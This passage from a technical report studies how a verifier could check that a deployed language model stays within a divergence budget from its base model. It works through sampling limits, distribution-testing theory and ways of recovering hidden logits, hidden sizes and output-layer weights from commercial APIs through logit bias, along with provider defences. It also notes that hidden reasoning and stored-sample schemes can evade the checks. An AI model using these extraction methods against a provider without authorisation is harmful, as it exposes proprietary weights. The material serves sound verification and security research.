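A verifier could tighten the bound by subtracting a certified lower bound on the deployed model's entropy. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit for methods that count how often answers repeat in a sample of N and that must be reliable for every possible distribution. The probability that such a method certifies more than ln(2kN²) nats is at most δ + 1.01/k, where δ is the method's permitted error rate and k is any number from 2 up. For 1,000 answers and k = 100, the limit is 19.1 nats, or 27.6 bits, which would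 lower the 500-bit bound for the unchanged base model to about 472 bits at best.

The limit is so low because a dishonest provider could hide a large divergence from anyone who sees only samples. Suppose it draws 200 million answers to a prompt from the base model, stores them, and serves one at random to each user. The served answers have log2 of 200 million, or 27.6 bits, of entropy, so their divergence from a base model with 500 bits of entropy is about 472 bits. A verifier who collects 1,000 answers has a 0.25% chance of seeing any answer twice. Scoring the answers under the base model doesn't reveal the scheme either, because they are all samples from that model. A provider is unlikely to run a chatbot this way, but a proof of compliance has to rule it out.

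Proving that a developer has exceeded a budget is easier. The deployed model's entropy is at most its cross-entropy under any third model r, so

KL(p || q) ≥ average of log2( r(y) / q(y) ) over the deployed model's answers

In the four-token example, a stand-in model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 gives a lower bound of 2.625 − 2, or 0.625 bits. This is 0.25 bits less than the deployed model's divergence from the base model, and the gap equals the deployed model's divergence from the stand-in. A verifier can train a stand-in on one batch of the deployed model's answers and compute the average on a second batch. A poor stand-in gives a low or even negative number, but the true average never exceeds the deployed model's divergence from the base model.

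McAllester and Stratos used a related method to estimate mutual information, the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the one that would hold if its two parts were independent. They estimated two entropies, each with a fitted model, and subtracted one from the other. On synthetic data with a true value of 106.29 nats, the method gave 104.18 after 3,000 training steps of 128 samples each. Because both terms came from fitted models, the estimate could be too high or too low. For randomly paired news articles it was −2.38 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. A verifier who can compute the base model's probabilities exactly has only one fitted term, so on average the error can only make the divergence look too small.

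### Sampling one position many times

With prefix-conditional sampling, the verifier can measure entropy one position at a time and avoid the limit on whole answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025), which aims to decide whether a particular model wrote a given text, describes the procedure in an appendix on models that don't return probabilities. At each position, the tester submits the preceding tokens, draws the next token m times, uses each token's share of the draws as its estimated probability, and computes the entropy from these shares. A verifier who can score the base can then compute the cross-entropy from the same shares and subtract the entropy from it.

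Their theory requires m to be at least ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²), where N is now the length of the text and ε can't exceed 1/(2K) for a vocabulary of K tokens. For a 500-token text, a vocabulary of 100,000 and δ at 5%, this is about 200 billion draws at every position. But in their experiments, 1,000 draws gave nearly the same detection performance as exact probabilities in most settings.

That result doesn't carry over to divergence budgets. Attributing a text only requires separating two sources whose scores differ clearly, while a budget might allow only a few bits of divergence over a whole answer. Entropy computed from the token counts in m draws is also too low on average, by roughly (number of plausible tokens − 1) / 2m nats. With 100 plausible tokens and 1,000 draws, the error is about 0.05 nats per position, or 25 nats over 500 such positions. This inflates the estimated divergence, so an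 honest developer could appear to have exceeded a small budget. Statistical corrections for this bias work well when every plausible token appears many times.

Rare tokens are a separate problem because they take many samples to detect. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 draws at one position to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, or 15 million draws over 500 positions. One appearance gives only a rough estimate of the token's probability, and estimating it to within about 20% takes some 25 appearances, or 250,000 draws at that position. Missing the token may matter little for the KL divergence. If the base model gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰, it contributes 0.0017 bits at one position and 0.8 bits over 500. But its probability ratio is above 100,000, so a verifier checking the maximum ratio needs to detect it.

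The verifier can estimate the divergence without sampling every position of every answer. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) treats a similar case, in which a tester can compute one distribution's conditional probabilities and draw conditional samples from the other. It estimates KL divergence by repeatedly choosing a random position, sampling the text before it, and measuring the divergence there, then multiplying the average by the length. The multiplication also magnifies errors, so estimating the total for a 500-token answer to within 5 nats requires estimating the average per position to within 0.01 nats.

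### When the verifier can only sample the base model

If the developer withholds the base model's weights and offers only text sampled from it, a theorem by McAllester and Stratos limits the divergence that can be certified. The theorem assumes that the first distribution in KL(p || q), here the deployed model, is completely known, and that the second, here the base model, is available only through N samples. No method that is reliable for every pair of distributions can then certify a divergence above ln N nats, except with a small probability of error. With a thousand base samples, the limit is 6.9 nats (10 bits), and with a million it is 13.8 nats (20 bits).

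The proof uses a second base model that is almost identical to the first. With probability 1/N it writes an answer from the deployed model's distribution, and otherwise it behaves like the original base. The deployed model is therefore at most N times as likely as the second base to write any given answer, so its divergence from the second base is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, N samples from the second base include none from the deployed model's distribution. Those samples are indistinguishable from samples of the original base, from which the deployed model may diverge by hundreds of nats. So N base samples can't establish that a probability ratio is much larger than N.

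The theorem doesn't cover the reverse case, where the verifier can score the base but only sample the deployed model. In that case, the stand-in method can prove a divergence of any size. The next table gives the limits for 1,000 independent whole answers from each model that the verifier can only sample.

| The verifier can | Proving a budget exceeded | Proving a budget kept |
|---|---|---|
| Score the base, sample the deployed model | Any size, with a good enough stand-in | Only if the cross-entropy is at most about 28 bits above the budget |
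| Score the deployed model, sample the base | Up to about 10 bits | Not possible |
| Sample both | Up to about 10 bits | Not possible |

The last column is marked "not possible" because the samples can't rule out that the base model almost never gives an answer the deployed model occasionally gives. The divergence grows as the base model's probability of that answer shrinks, and 1,000 samples can't set a lower bound on that probability.

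A verifier who can only sample both models can still prove modest divergences by counting how often a feature appears in each model's answers, because grouping outputs into classes never increases the divergence. If the base model refuses a request 1% of the time and the deployed model refuses it half the time, the divergence is at least 2.3 bits. If a feature appears in none of 1,000 base answers and all 1,000 deployed answers, the base rate is below about 0.3% and the deployed rate is above 99.7%, each with 95% confidence. The divergence is then at least 8.3 bits, close to the theorem's limit of 10 bits.

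Estimators that use trained classifiers or nearest neighbours can return numbers above ln N, but without any guarantee. McAllester and Stratos compared several on the synthetic data, where the true value is 106.29 nats, using 128 samples per step (ln 128 is 4.85). One popular estimator returned 61.96, and another, whose formula has a built-in ceiling, returned exactly 4.85. McAllester and Stratos describe the estimators that went above the ceiling as highly unstable.

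Statisticians usually add an assumption to get guarantees. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016), for example, studies pairs of distributions whose probability ratio stays below a known bound. For a verifier, this assumption would cap the maximum ratio, which is a stricter condition than the KL budget in question.

If the developer allows sampling from the base model after a given prefix, the limit of ln N applies at each position instead of to the whole answer. A hundred draws at a position can support up to 4.6 nats there, so sampling at every position of a long answer could in principle prove that the total is large.

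### What each kind of query is worth

Computer scientists who work on distribution testing study how many queries it takes to learn something about an unknown distribution. They model access as an oracle, a device that answers one type of question. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, compared several of them, and most API features have a close counterpart:

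| API feature | Oracle |
|---|---|
| Whole answers as text | Sampling |
| Answers with the log-probability of each sampled token | Probability-revealing samples |
| Scoring any submitted text | Evaluation |
| Generation and scoring together | Dual access |
| Continuing an opening that the verifier wrote | Conditional sampling, restricted to prefixes |
| The same, with log-probabilities for the sampled tokens | Probability-revealing conditional sampling |

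Entropy shows the gains from dual access most clearly, and it's the quantity a verifier lacks when only the base can be scored. Estimating the entropy of a distribution over M possible outcomes from samples alone takes a number of samples proportional to M / log M. Canonne and Rubinfeld proved that dual access needs at most about log²(M/Δ) / Δ² queries for an error of Δ. A 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible values, so sampling alone is infeasible, while dual access needs about 330,000 queries for an error of 10 nats, ignoring constant factors. *Streaming and Sublinear Approximation of Entropy and Information Distances* gives a bound for the same access that depends on the entropy itself. For an entropy of 350 nats and an error of 3%, it comes to about 18,000 queries. Both bounds cover the worst case. The sample sizes in the previous section were smaller because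 they relied on the variance a verifier observes.

Much of this gain doesn't require evaluation, meaning the ability to score arbitrary text. Entropy is the average of −log p over the model's own outputs, so the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens are enough to estimate it. Similarly, *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) gives an algorithm that estimates roughly how many outcomes carry nearly all of the probability, using only the probabilities of items it has already drawn. Evaluation matters when the verifier wants to know about text that the model didn't happen to write. The same distinction applies when the verifier chooses the opening of the text. *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (2022) notes that an oracle that returns a conditional sample with its probability is weaker than conditional sampling and evaluation together.

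Conditional sampling helps by breaking a long string into small choices. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) lists some versions that restrict the outcome to a pair of items, to an interval, or to strings with every symbol but one held fixed. In *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2019), the tester can fix any of the symbols in a string and sample the rest, which for several basic tests reduces the number of samples from exponential to polynomial in the string's length. With an API that continues a partial answer, the verifier can fix only the beginning.

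In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) work out how much prefix access helps in estimating the total variation distance between language models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Without prefix access, even testing whether two distributions over strings of n bits are identical takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. With prefix access, their method needs about n²K/ε² queries for n tokens, at most K possible next tokens at each position and an error of ε. If the API returns full next-token distributions, n/ε² queries are enough, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 500 tokens, K = 20 and an error of 0.05, that is 2 billion queries with sampling alone and 200,000 with full distributions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

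The method for full distributions samples answers y from the deployed model and averages 1 − q(y)/p(y), counting negative values as zero. In the four-token example, A and B contribute 0, C contributes 0.5 and D contributes 0.75, and the average is the true distance of 0.5. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so one very unlikely answer can't ruin the estimate.

Price and colleagues also treat a sampled token as a very noisy estimate of the next-token distribution, with probability 1 for the token drawn and 0 for the rest. Averaged over many draws, the estimate is correct. They measure the noise as the variance of the estimated probabilities relative to the true ones. For a single draw, it equals the number of possible tokens minus 1, which is 3 in the four-token example. They then ran five Qwen models and found that the log-probabilities the serving software returned for repeated identical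 queries were far less noisy than sampled tokens. An API whose log-probabilities vary a little from run to run is therefore still much more useful than one that returns only text.

Total variation is used here instead of KL divergence because KL divergence can be infinite when, for example, one service samples from the 20 most likely tokens and another from the 30 most likely, and finite samples can't settle whether this has happened. A verifier has the same problem if they can reach the base model only through a service that samples from a truncated set of tokens.

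A total variation estimate is of little use for checking a KL budget, though. By Pinsker's inequality, a distance of d implies a KL divergence of at least 2d² nats. In the four-token example, this lower bound is 0.5 nats and the true value is 0.61. Even when the distance is close to 1, the bound is only about 2 nats. Sharper inequalities give somewhat higher bounds, but the distance between two different models soon gets close to 1 as answers get longer, and the estimate then can't be used to distinguish a divergence of 20 nats from one of 200.

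### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

When an API withholds a model's reasoning, the data-processing inequality guarantees only that the visible answers diverge no more than the full outputs do. The chain rule gives the size of the gap. For a hidden trace z and a visible answer a,

KL over (z, a) = KL over a + average over a of KL between the two distributions of z given a

The last term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. It measures how much the two models' reasoning differs when they give the same answer, and the verifier never observes it.

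This term can account for nearly all of the divergence. Suppose a model writes 2,000 hidden tokens that diverge from the base model by 0.05 bits each and then outputs yes or no. The full divergence is at least 100 bits. If the base model outputs yes half the time, the visible divergence is at most 1 bit. Measuring the visible answers can therefore show that a developer has exceeded a budget for the full output, but it can't show that the developer has stayed within it.

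If the hidden tokens affect the world only through the answer, a cap on the probability ratio of the visible text is enough for Taylor's bound on expected harm. If the model also searches the web or runs programs while it reasons, those actions are outputs too, and the cap doesn't cover them.

Hidden reasoning also makes repeated sampling at one position unreliable. After a visible opening, the correct next-token distribution is an average over all the reasoning that could have led to that opening, weighted by how likely it was to do so. If the verifier submits the opening and the model reasons afresh, or doesn't reason at all, the draws come from a different distribution. The verifier therefore has to sample whole answers, with the limits described above. Counting still works well when the answers are very short. For a question with four options, estimating the entropy of the choices from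 1,000 complete responses gives a bias of only about 0.0015 nats.

### Why no finite sample verifies a maximum ratio

No finite number of samples can confirm a cap on the maximum probability ratio. The proof comes from research on differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that publish results from personal data. Its pure form requires that adding or removing one person's record never changes the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, proved that an outsider who can only run such an algorithm can't verify this with a finite number of queries.

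The proof needs only two outcomes, one common and one rare. Suppose the deployed model writes a certain phrase once in a billion answers. The base model might also write it once in a billion, making the ratio between the two probabilities 1, or once in a billion billion, making the ratio a billion. A verifier who collects a million answers from each model will almost certainly never see the phrase, and so can't tell the two cases apart. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works with a rarer phrase. In the second case the phrase adds only about 0.00000003 bits to the KL divergence, so a check on that average would also pass.

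Samples can still refute a proposed cap on the ratio between the deployed and base models' output probabilities. If a phrase appears in a tenth of the deployed model's answers and in none of 1,000 base answers, the deployed model very likely produces it more than 30 times as often as the base model does.

Gilbert and McMillan found two ways to make verification possible with a finite number of queries. One is to assume that every outcome has a probability of at least some β and to give the verifier an untrusted description of the distributions to check. For a fixed precision, any test then needs at least on the order of 1/β queries, and theirs needs about 1/β². Language models routinely give tokens probabilities of one in a billion, so for a single position the minimum is on the order of a billion queries, and their test needs about a billion billion.

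The other option is to let the cap fail on outputs with a small total probability δ. Their test for this version needs no description of the distributions, but for a ratio of 16, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a precision of 0.01 in δ, it takes on the order of a trillion samples at one position. The relaxed cap also permits an output that the base almost never produces, as long as its probability stays below δ, which defeats the purpose of capping the ratio.

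With scoring access to both models, the verifier could compute the exact ratio for any text, which would remove the statistical difficulty. But finding the text with the largest ratio among 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers would still be a search problem, even with both sets of weights.

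## Recovering hidden probabilities through API parameters

In 2023 and early 2024, OpenAI and Google offered a logit bias parameter in their APIs. Developers use it to ban words or steer a model toward a fixed set of answers. Researchers found that they could also use it to recover the probability of any token in the vocabulary, including tokens the API never lists. A verifier without scoring access could have regained it this way.

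### Binary search with logit bias alone

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's next-token distribution. They needed probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but a typical API at the time returned at most the top five. To recover the rest, they set the temperature to zero, so that the API always output the token with the highest logit, and added a bias to a single token's logit. The smallest bias that makes the API output that token equals the gap between its logit and the top token's.

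In the four-token example, D is the top token with a logit of 1.39, and A has a logit of 0. The verifier doubles the bias on A until the output changes. Biases of 0.5 and 1 still produce D and a bias of 2 produces A, so the gap between the two logits is between 1 and 2. A bias of 1.5 produces A, then 1.25 and 1.375 produce D, and further halving of the interval converges to 1.386.

The same search gives a gap of 1.386 for B and 0.693 for C. A token with a gap of g is e^(−g) times as likely as D, so the relative weights of A, B, C and D are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2, recovers the hidden probabilities of 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 from an API that returned only tokens.

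The division requires the gaps of all tokens with appreciable probability. If the API also returns the log-probability of the top token, D, the verifier can skip the division and subtract A's gap from that log-probability. A's log-probability is then −0.693 − 1.386 = −2.079, so its probability is 0.125. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes this shortcut, but with a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would give A a probability of 2.

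Each query halves the interval that contains the gap. With a range of 100 and a precision of one millionth, the search needs log2 of 100 million, or about 27 queries per token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 2.66 million queries for one next-token distribution. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives 800,000 for the same settings. That figure matches a base-10 logarithm (8 queries per token), but halving an interval requires base 2, so the method needs about 3.3 times as many queries as the paper estimates. A verifier estimating a divergence can accept less precision, and an error of 0.01 nats per token takes 13 or 14 queries per token.

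Morris and colleagues tested the search on a simulated API built from a local copy of the open model Llama-2, and compared it with sampling many tokens and counting them. The search gave useful results in fewer queries because the probabilities of very unlikely tokens contain information about the hidden prompt, and those tokens almost never appear in random samples. They measured success by prompt reconstruction, which depends on unlikely tokens far more than KL divergence does.

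### Comparing a token with a reference token

If the API returns log-probabilities after applying the bias, a single query can replace the whole search. The difficulty is that a bias on one token changes the sum in the softmax function, and with it every log-probability. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, remove this effect with a reference token R, usually the most likely one. Let z be a token's true logit, B the bias on token i, y the log-probabilities that the API returns, and S the new sum in the softmax. Then

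y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + B − log S

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the unknown S:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The paper prints this equation with −B, but the four-token example confirms that the sign should be plus. The verifier boosts A by a factor of 8, a bias of about 2.08, and uses D as the reference. The exponentials become 8, 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 15, so the API returns 0.533 for A and 0.267 for D. A is now twice as likely as D, so without the factor of 8 it is a quarter as likely. Since D has a probability of 0.5 without the bias, A has 0.125. With the printed sign, A would come out 16 times as likely as D.

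An API that lists five log-probabilities can return four boosted tokens and the reference token in one response, so recovering the full distribution over 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Morris and colleagues had already described a version for a list of two log-probabilities, and it reduces to the same ratio.

For a single token, the verifier doesn't need a reference at all. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, were searching for prompts that would make GPT-3.5 write specific harmful strings, so they needed the probability of text that they had chosen themselves. They boosted each token of the text into the top five and corrected its probability with

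p = p′ / ( e^B · (1 − p′) + p′ )

where p′ is the probability under the bias. For A this is 0.533 / (8 × 0.467 + 0.533), which again gives 0.125. The bias has to be about the right size. If it is too small, the token doesn't reach the list, and if it is too large, p′ is so close to 1 that rounding destroys the information. Hayase and colleagues set B to minus the logarithm of an estimate of p, which puts p′ a little above one half when the estimate is right. This worked more than 99% of the time, because they had already scored a nearly identical text. A verifier could take the estimate from the base model, though it would be worst for the tokens whose probability fine-tuning has changed most.

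This is equivalent to scoring access but takes more calls and tokens. OpenAI's API accepted only one set of biases per generation, so each token of the text needed its own call, with the prompt and all the preceding tokens sent again. Scoring a 500-token answer to a 50-token prompt takes 500 calls and, by the formula in the paper, about 150,000 tokens.

The recovered values were also slightly noisy. Hayase and colleagues scored the same eight-token text 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and got a standard deviation of 0.068 nats. They attributed the noise to the API because their own numerical error was below about 0.001. If the noise is independent between tokens, the standard deviation grows to about 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. This is small when the log ratio varies by 20 nats from one answer to the next.

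### One log-probability or none

Carlini and colleagues also considered a much more restricted API, which returns only the log-probability of the top token and accepts no bias other than −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase depends on how likely the other token was. If y is the top token's log-probability before the change and y′ after it,

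p = ( 1 − e^(y − y′) ) / ( 1 − 1/e )

When the verifier lowers A's logit in the four-token example, D's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.543. The ratio of the old probability to the new one is 0.921, so A's probability is (1 − 0.921) / 0.632 = 0.125. The method is least accurate for very unlikely tokens, which are the ones a verifier would most like to check. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, lowering its logit changes the top token's log-probability by less than a billionth, which is lost in rounding.

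Even when the API returns no log-probabilities, a verifier can search for logits much faster than one token at a time. OpenAI's API accepted biases on up to 300 tokens at once. When the API outputs token k, k's biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's, so one query gives hundreds of inequalities. Carlini and colleagues keep an interval of possible values for each logit and narrow it using all the inequalities collected so far. Their best version also chooses biases that make the tokens being estimated roughly equally likely to be output, because a predictable output gives little information.

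The table gives the precision and cost that they measured. The last column multiplies the cost by a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four tokens per query | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| Five tokens per query, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of −1 only | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
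| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Inequalities from many tokens | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Inequalities with balanced biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

In theory, reading five tokens per query takes only 0.2 queries per logit. This requires solving for all five logits at once from the probability that the bias leaves for the rest of the vocabulary. When the bias is large, that probability is almost zero, so rounding corrupts it and the verifier has to query again with a different bias. Finlayson and colleagues ran into the same instability and also fell back on a reference token.

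The best method without log-probabilities is close to a theoretical limit. Each query returns one of about 300 possible tokens, which gives at most 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, finding each one to 18 bits of precision takes at least 3.0 queries, and Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7. Real logits are more predictable, so a method that used their usual pattern could need fewer.

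### The low-rank output layer

All these methods query every token in the vocabulary, but the logits aren't independent of each other. A language model computes them in its last step by multiplying a fixed matrix, which has one row per token, by a much shorter list of numbers called the hidden vector. Finlayson and colleagues work with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, so for any prompt, those 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits.

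Suppose the hidden vector in the four-token model is a single number h, and the matrix rows for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The example's logits of 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39 then correspond to h = 0.69. If a verifier finds that C's logit is 1.1 above A's after some other text, h must be 1.1, and the verifier can work out that D's logit is 2.2 without querying D.

A real verifier doesn't know the matrix, but it can instead recover the complete distributions after 4,096 different prompts. The logits after any new text are a weighted combination of the logits from those prompts, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. The verifier therefore reads the probabilities of about 4,096 tokens in the new distribution, solves a system of linear equations for the weights, and computes the probabilities of the other 96,000 or so.

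At five tokens per call, this reduces the calls needed to recover a new distribution from 20,000 to about 800, or from 25,000 to about 1,000 with the stable reference-token method. The setup takes 82 million calls, which Finlayson and colleagues priced at $410, but it is needed only once per model, and whoever does it can publish the result for others. The same method also reduces binary search without log-probabilities from 2.66 million calls to about 110,000 (4,096 tokens at 27 queries each).

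Recovering a full distribution from OpenAI's API took more calls because identical queries returned different probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues modelled the API as a small number of slightly different copies of the model, with a randomly chosen copy answering each query. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the difference between those tokens' log-probabilities to identify which copy had answered. With four copies, a full distribution takes about 133,000 calls.

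The set of distributions that a model can produce, called its image, also works as a signature. "Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" tested an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70m against the images of several checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only the image of the checkpoint that had produced it. The paper proposes monitoring a deployed model this way. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has probably fine-tuned all of it.

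A signature of this kind can help a verifier check a model's identity. If a developer fine-tuned a model without changing its output layer, the base model it offers for comparison should have the same image as the deployed one, and unrelated models are very unlikely to match. A mismatch proves little, since full fine-tuning also changes the image. The signature does not measure divergence, because a new system prompt could change every answer without changing the image, while neighbouring checkpoints that write almost the same text have different images.

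### What researchers extracted from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues used recovered logits to find the output matrix and the size of the hidden vector. To find the size, they collected logit vectors for many random prompts and counted how many were linearly independent. The count stops rising when it reaches the size of the hidden vector, because every further logit vector is a linear combination of earlier ones. On six open models, this gave the right size to within one for all but GPT-2 Small, where it gave 757 instead of 768. This is because, at the precision they used, that model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions.

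They then ran the reference-token method on five production models, the only ones for which they could get permission in advance. OpenAI confirmed that every size they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
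| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the extracted matrix matched the real one almost exactly, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the API's outputs. The researchers did not extract the matrices of the other three models, to protect the weights. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they later deleted the data.

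Finlayson and colleagues made their own estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, using nearly 6,000 distributions collected in February 2024. The count levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the true size was probably 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted output would push the count up. This is a reasonable guess, but the published evidence doesn't confirm it.

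Carlini and colleagues extracted the matrix of a single layer and saw no obvious way to extract more of the model. For a verifier, it is more relevant that they recovered production logits accurately enough to reconstruct that layer. Their experiments also depended on the provider's consent, and a provider willing to give a verifier the same consent could more easily offer scoring access directly.

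### What recovered probabilities add to a divergence estimate

If the API returns the log-probability of each sampled token, a verifier has little use for complete distributions. Plain Monte Carlo needs only those log-probabilities from the deployed model, and a single call returns them along with the answer. Recovering the complete next-token distributions for a 500-token answer takes about 400,000 calls, or 800 per token, even after the setup. Each call also has to resend the answer up to that point, which adds up to about 100 million tokens.

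The complete distributions would let the verifier use the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, but that estimator reduced the number of samples needed by at most a factor of 17 in measurements, which is far too little to justify 400,000 calls per answer.

Recovering individual probabilities is more useful, especially when the developer offers the base model only through an API. The base model may assign many of the deployed model's tokens probabilities too low for the API to list. The method of Hayase and colleagues recovers each missing probability with one API call. For the 1,540 answers in the earlier example, this takes 770,000 calls and about 230 million tokens, which is a large but feasible job.

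Logit bias also helps when the API returns no log-probabilities, because it can remove most of the 25-nat error that token counts caused in the earlier entropy example. The verifier estimates only the top token's probability by counting, then finds the gap between its logit and the sampled token's by binary search on the logit bias. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 at every position and the verifier draws 1,000 tokens at each, the estimation bias over the whole answer is about 0.25 nats and the random error about 0.7 nats. This takes half a million draws per answer, plus about 7,000 search queries.

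Complete distributions have a clear advantage for checking a cap on the maximum probability ratio, which samples alone can't confirm. A verifier who recovers both models' distributions after a given text can calculate the largest ratio at that position across all tokens, including those that neither model would produce in a million draws. This takes about 50,000 calls for the two models without the setup. The result holds only for the text the verifier chose. The low-rank shortcut is also risky here because small errors in the measured logits can grow when the verifier solves for the weights.

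Even a small amount of unrecovered probability can leave considerable uncertainty. Morris and colleagues found that Llama-2's 1,000 most likely tokens held 98% of the probability on average. Under the assumptions used earlier for top-k lists, the missing 2% leaves a gap of about 0.4 bits per token, or 200 bits over 500 tokens. A verifier who recovers probabilities only for the base model's 1,000 most likely tokens could also miss a low-ranked token that fine-tuning had made much more likely.

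Recovered log-probabilities, like returned ones, also miss anything the provider does after computing them, such as showing the best of 16 answers.

### Defences and their effect on a verifier

Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. both discuss how a provider could block the extraction. The simplest way is to remove logit bias, and Finlayson et al. knew of no method that recovers complete distributions without logit bias. A verifier could still compute Monte Carlo estimates from the log-probabilities of sampled tokens, but could no longer score text of its own choosing. Removing logit bias would also take away a feature users rely on for constrained output.

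Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens and expect this to prevent their attack, but it works only if the API reports log-probabilities from before the ban. Banning a token is the same as giving it an extremely negative bias, so their method for a bias of −1 seems to extend to bans. If the API calculates the top token's log-probability after the ban, the banned token's original probability is 1 − e^(y − y′), where y and y′ are the top token's log-probabilities before and after the ban. When the verifier bans A in the four-token example, D's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.571, so A's original probability is 1 − 0.5/0.571, or 0.125.

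Another proposal is to forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A verifier could get around this rule by requesting the top token's log-probability in one query and running the binary search in others. A limit on biased queries per prompt would stop anyone from recovering a complete distribution. It would hardly affect scoring a chosen text, because each token follows a different prefix and usually needs one biased query.

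Noise in the logits is a more serious obstacle for a verifier. Carlini and colleagues simulated noise that stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt, so repeating the query would not average it out. If the provider also samples from the noisy logits, the noise is part of the deployed model and should count toward its divergence from the base model. If the provider adds noise only to the values it reports, the divergence estimate is wrong by an unknown amount. Storing weights at lower precision doesn't have the same effect. Llama-7B's hidden size was just as easy to recover with 8-bit or 4-bit weights as with 16-bit ones.

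A provider could defeat the low-rank shortcut by changing the model itself, though this wouldn't affect the methods that work token by token. It could split the last layer into two layers with a nonlinear step between them, which would make the model more expensive to run. It could also add dummy dimensions after training. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, which then appeared to have a hidden size of 1,024.

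Morris and colleagues, who wanted to protect prompts, concluded that the only foolproof defence is to return text alone and fix the temperature at zero. This defence would make it easier for a verifier to measure divergence, because the cross-entropy bound is exact at that setting.

### Routes that closed and routes that remained

OpenAI removed the most direct way to obtain hidden probabilities around September 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for user-supplied text. Users could still recover them with logit bias until March 2024. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI changed its API so that the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities it returned. The reference-token method, the method with a bias of −1 and Hayase and colleagues' correction then stopped working, at least for OpenAI's models. Google also modified its API in response to the disclosure.

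Binary search still worked after the change, because the bias continued to affect which token the model produced. Hayase and colleagues reported that it was possible in May 2024, and *Better Language Model Inversion* described OpenAI's API in 2025 as offering the logit bias, greedy decoding and top-token log-probability that the shortcut needs. At 14 queries per token, scoring a 500-token answer this way takes about 7,000 calls, 14 times as many as before the change.

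Carlini and colleagues suggested that other parameters, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also leak logits. Since temperature divides every logit, the verifier can count two tokens at a high temperature T and multiply the logarithm of the ratio of their counts by T to recover the original log ratio. At a temperature of 2, the four-token model produces A half as often as D, and squaring that ratio gives the correct 0.25. A token normally 500 million times less likely than the top token would appear once for every 22,000 times the top token does. However, the counting error in the logarithm also doubles, and at higher temperatures most draws from a large vocabulary go to other tokens.

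The earlier methods recover only differences between logits, since adding the same constant to all of them changes neither the probabilities nor the winning token. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen, 2026) shows that rounding during bias addition reveals this constant. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the result of adding a bias depends slightly on the logit's original size, which can change which token wins a near-tie. Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries that return only tokens recover a pair of logits exactly. Chen evaluated recovery on 11 public models and found that subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias removed the leak in controlled experiments.

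The constant does not affect the KL divergence because the softmax cancels it. Two models that differ only in this constant give every text the same probability, so the divergence between them is zero, but the new method can still tell them apart.

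## Experiments and monitoring: how large the divergence is and how small a change shows

Researchers with the weights of two open models can score any text under both, without the workarounds an API requires. Their measurements give a rough idea of how far fine-tuning moves a model from its parent. Other researchers have monitored commercial APIs and tested how small a change they could detect.

### How far fine-tuned models move from their parents

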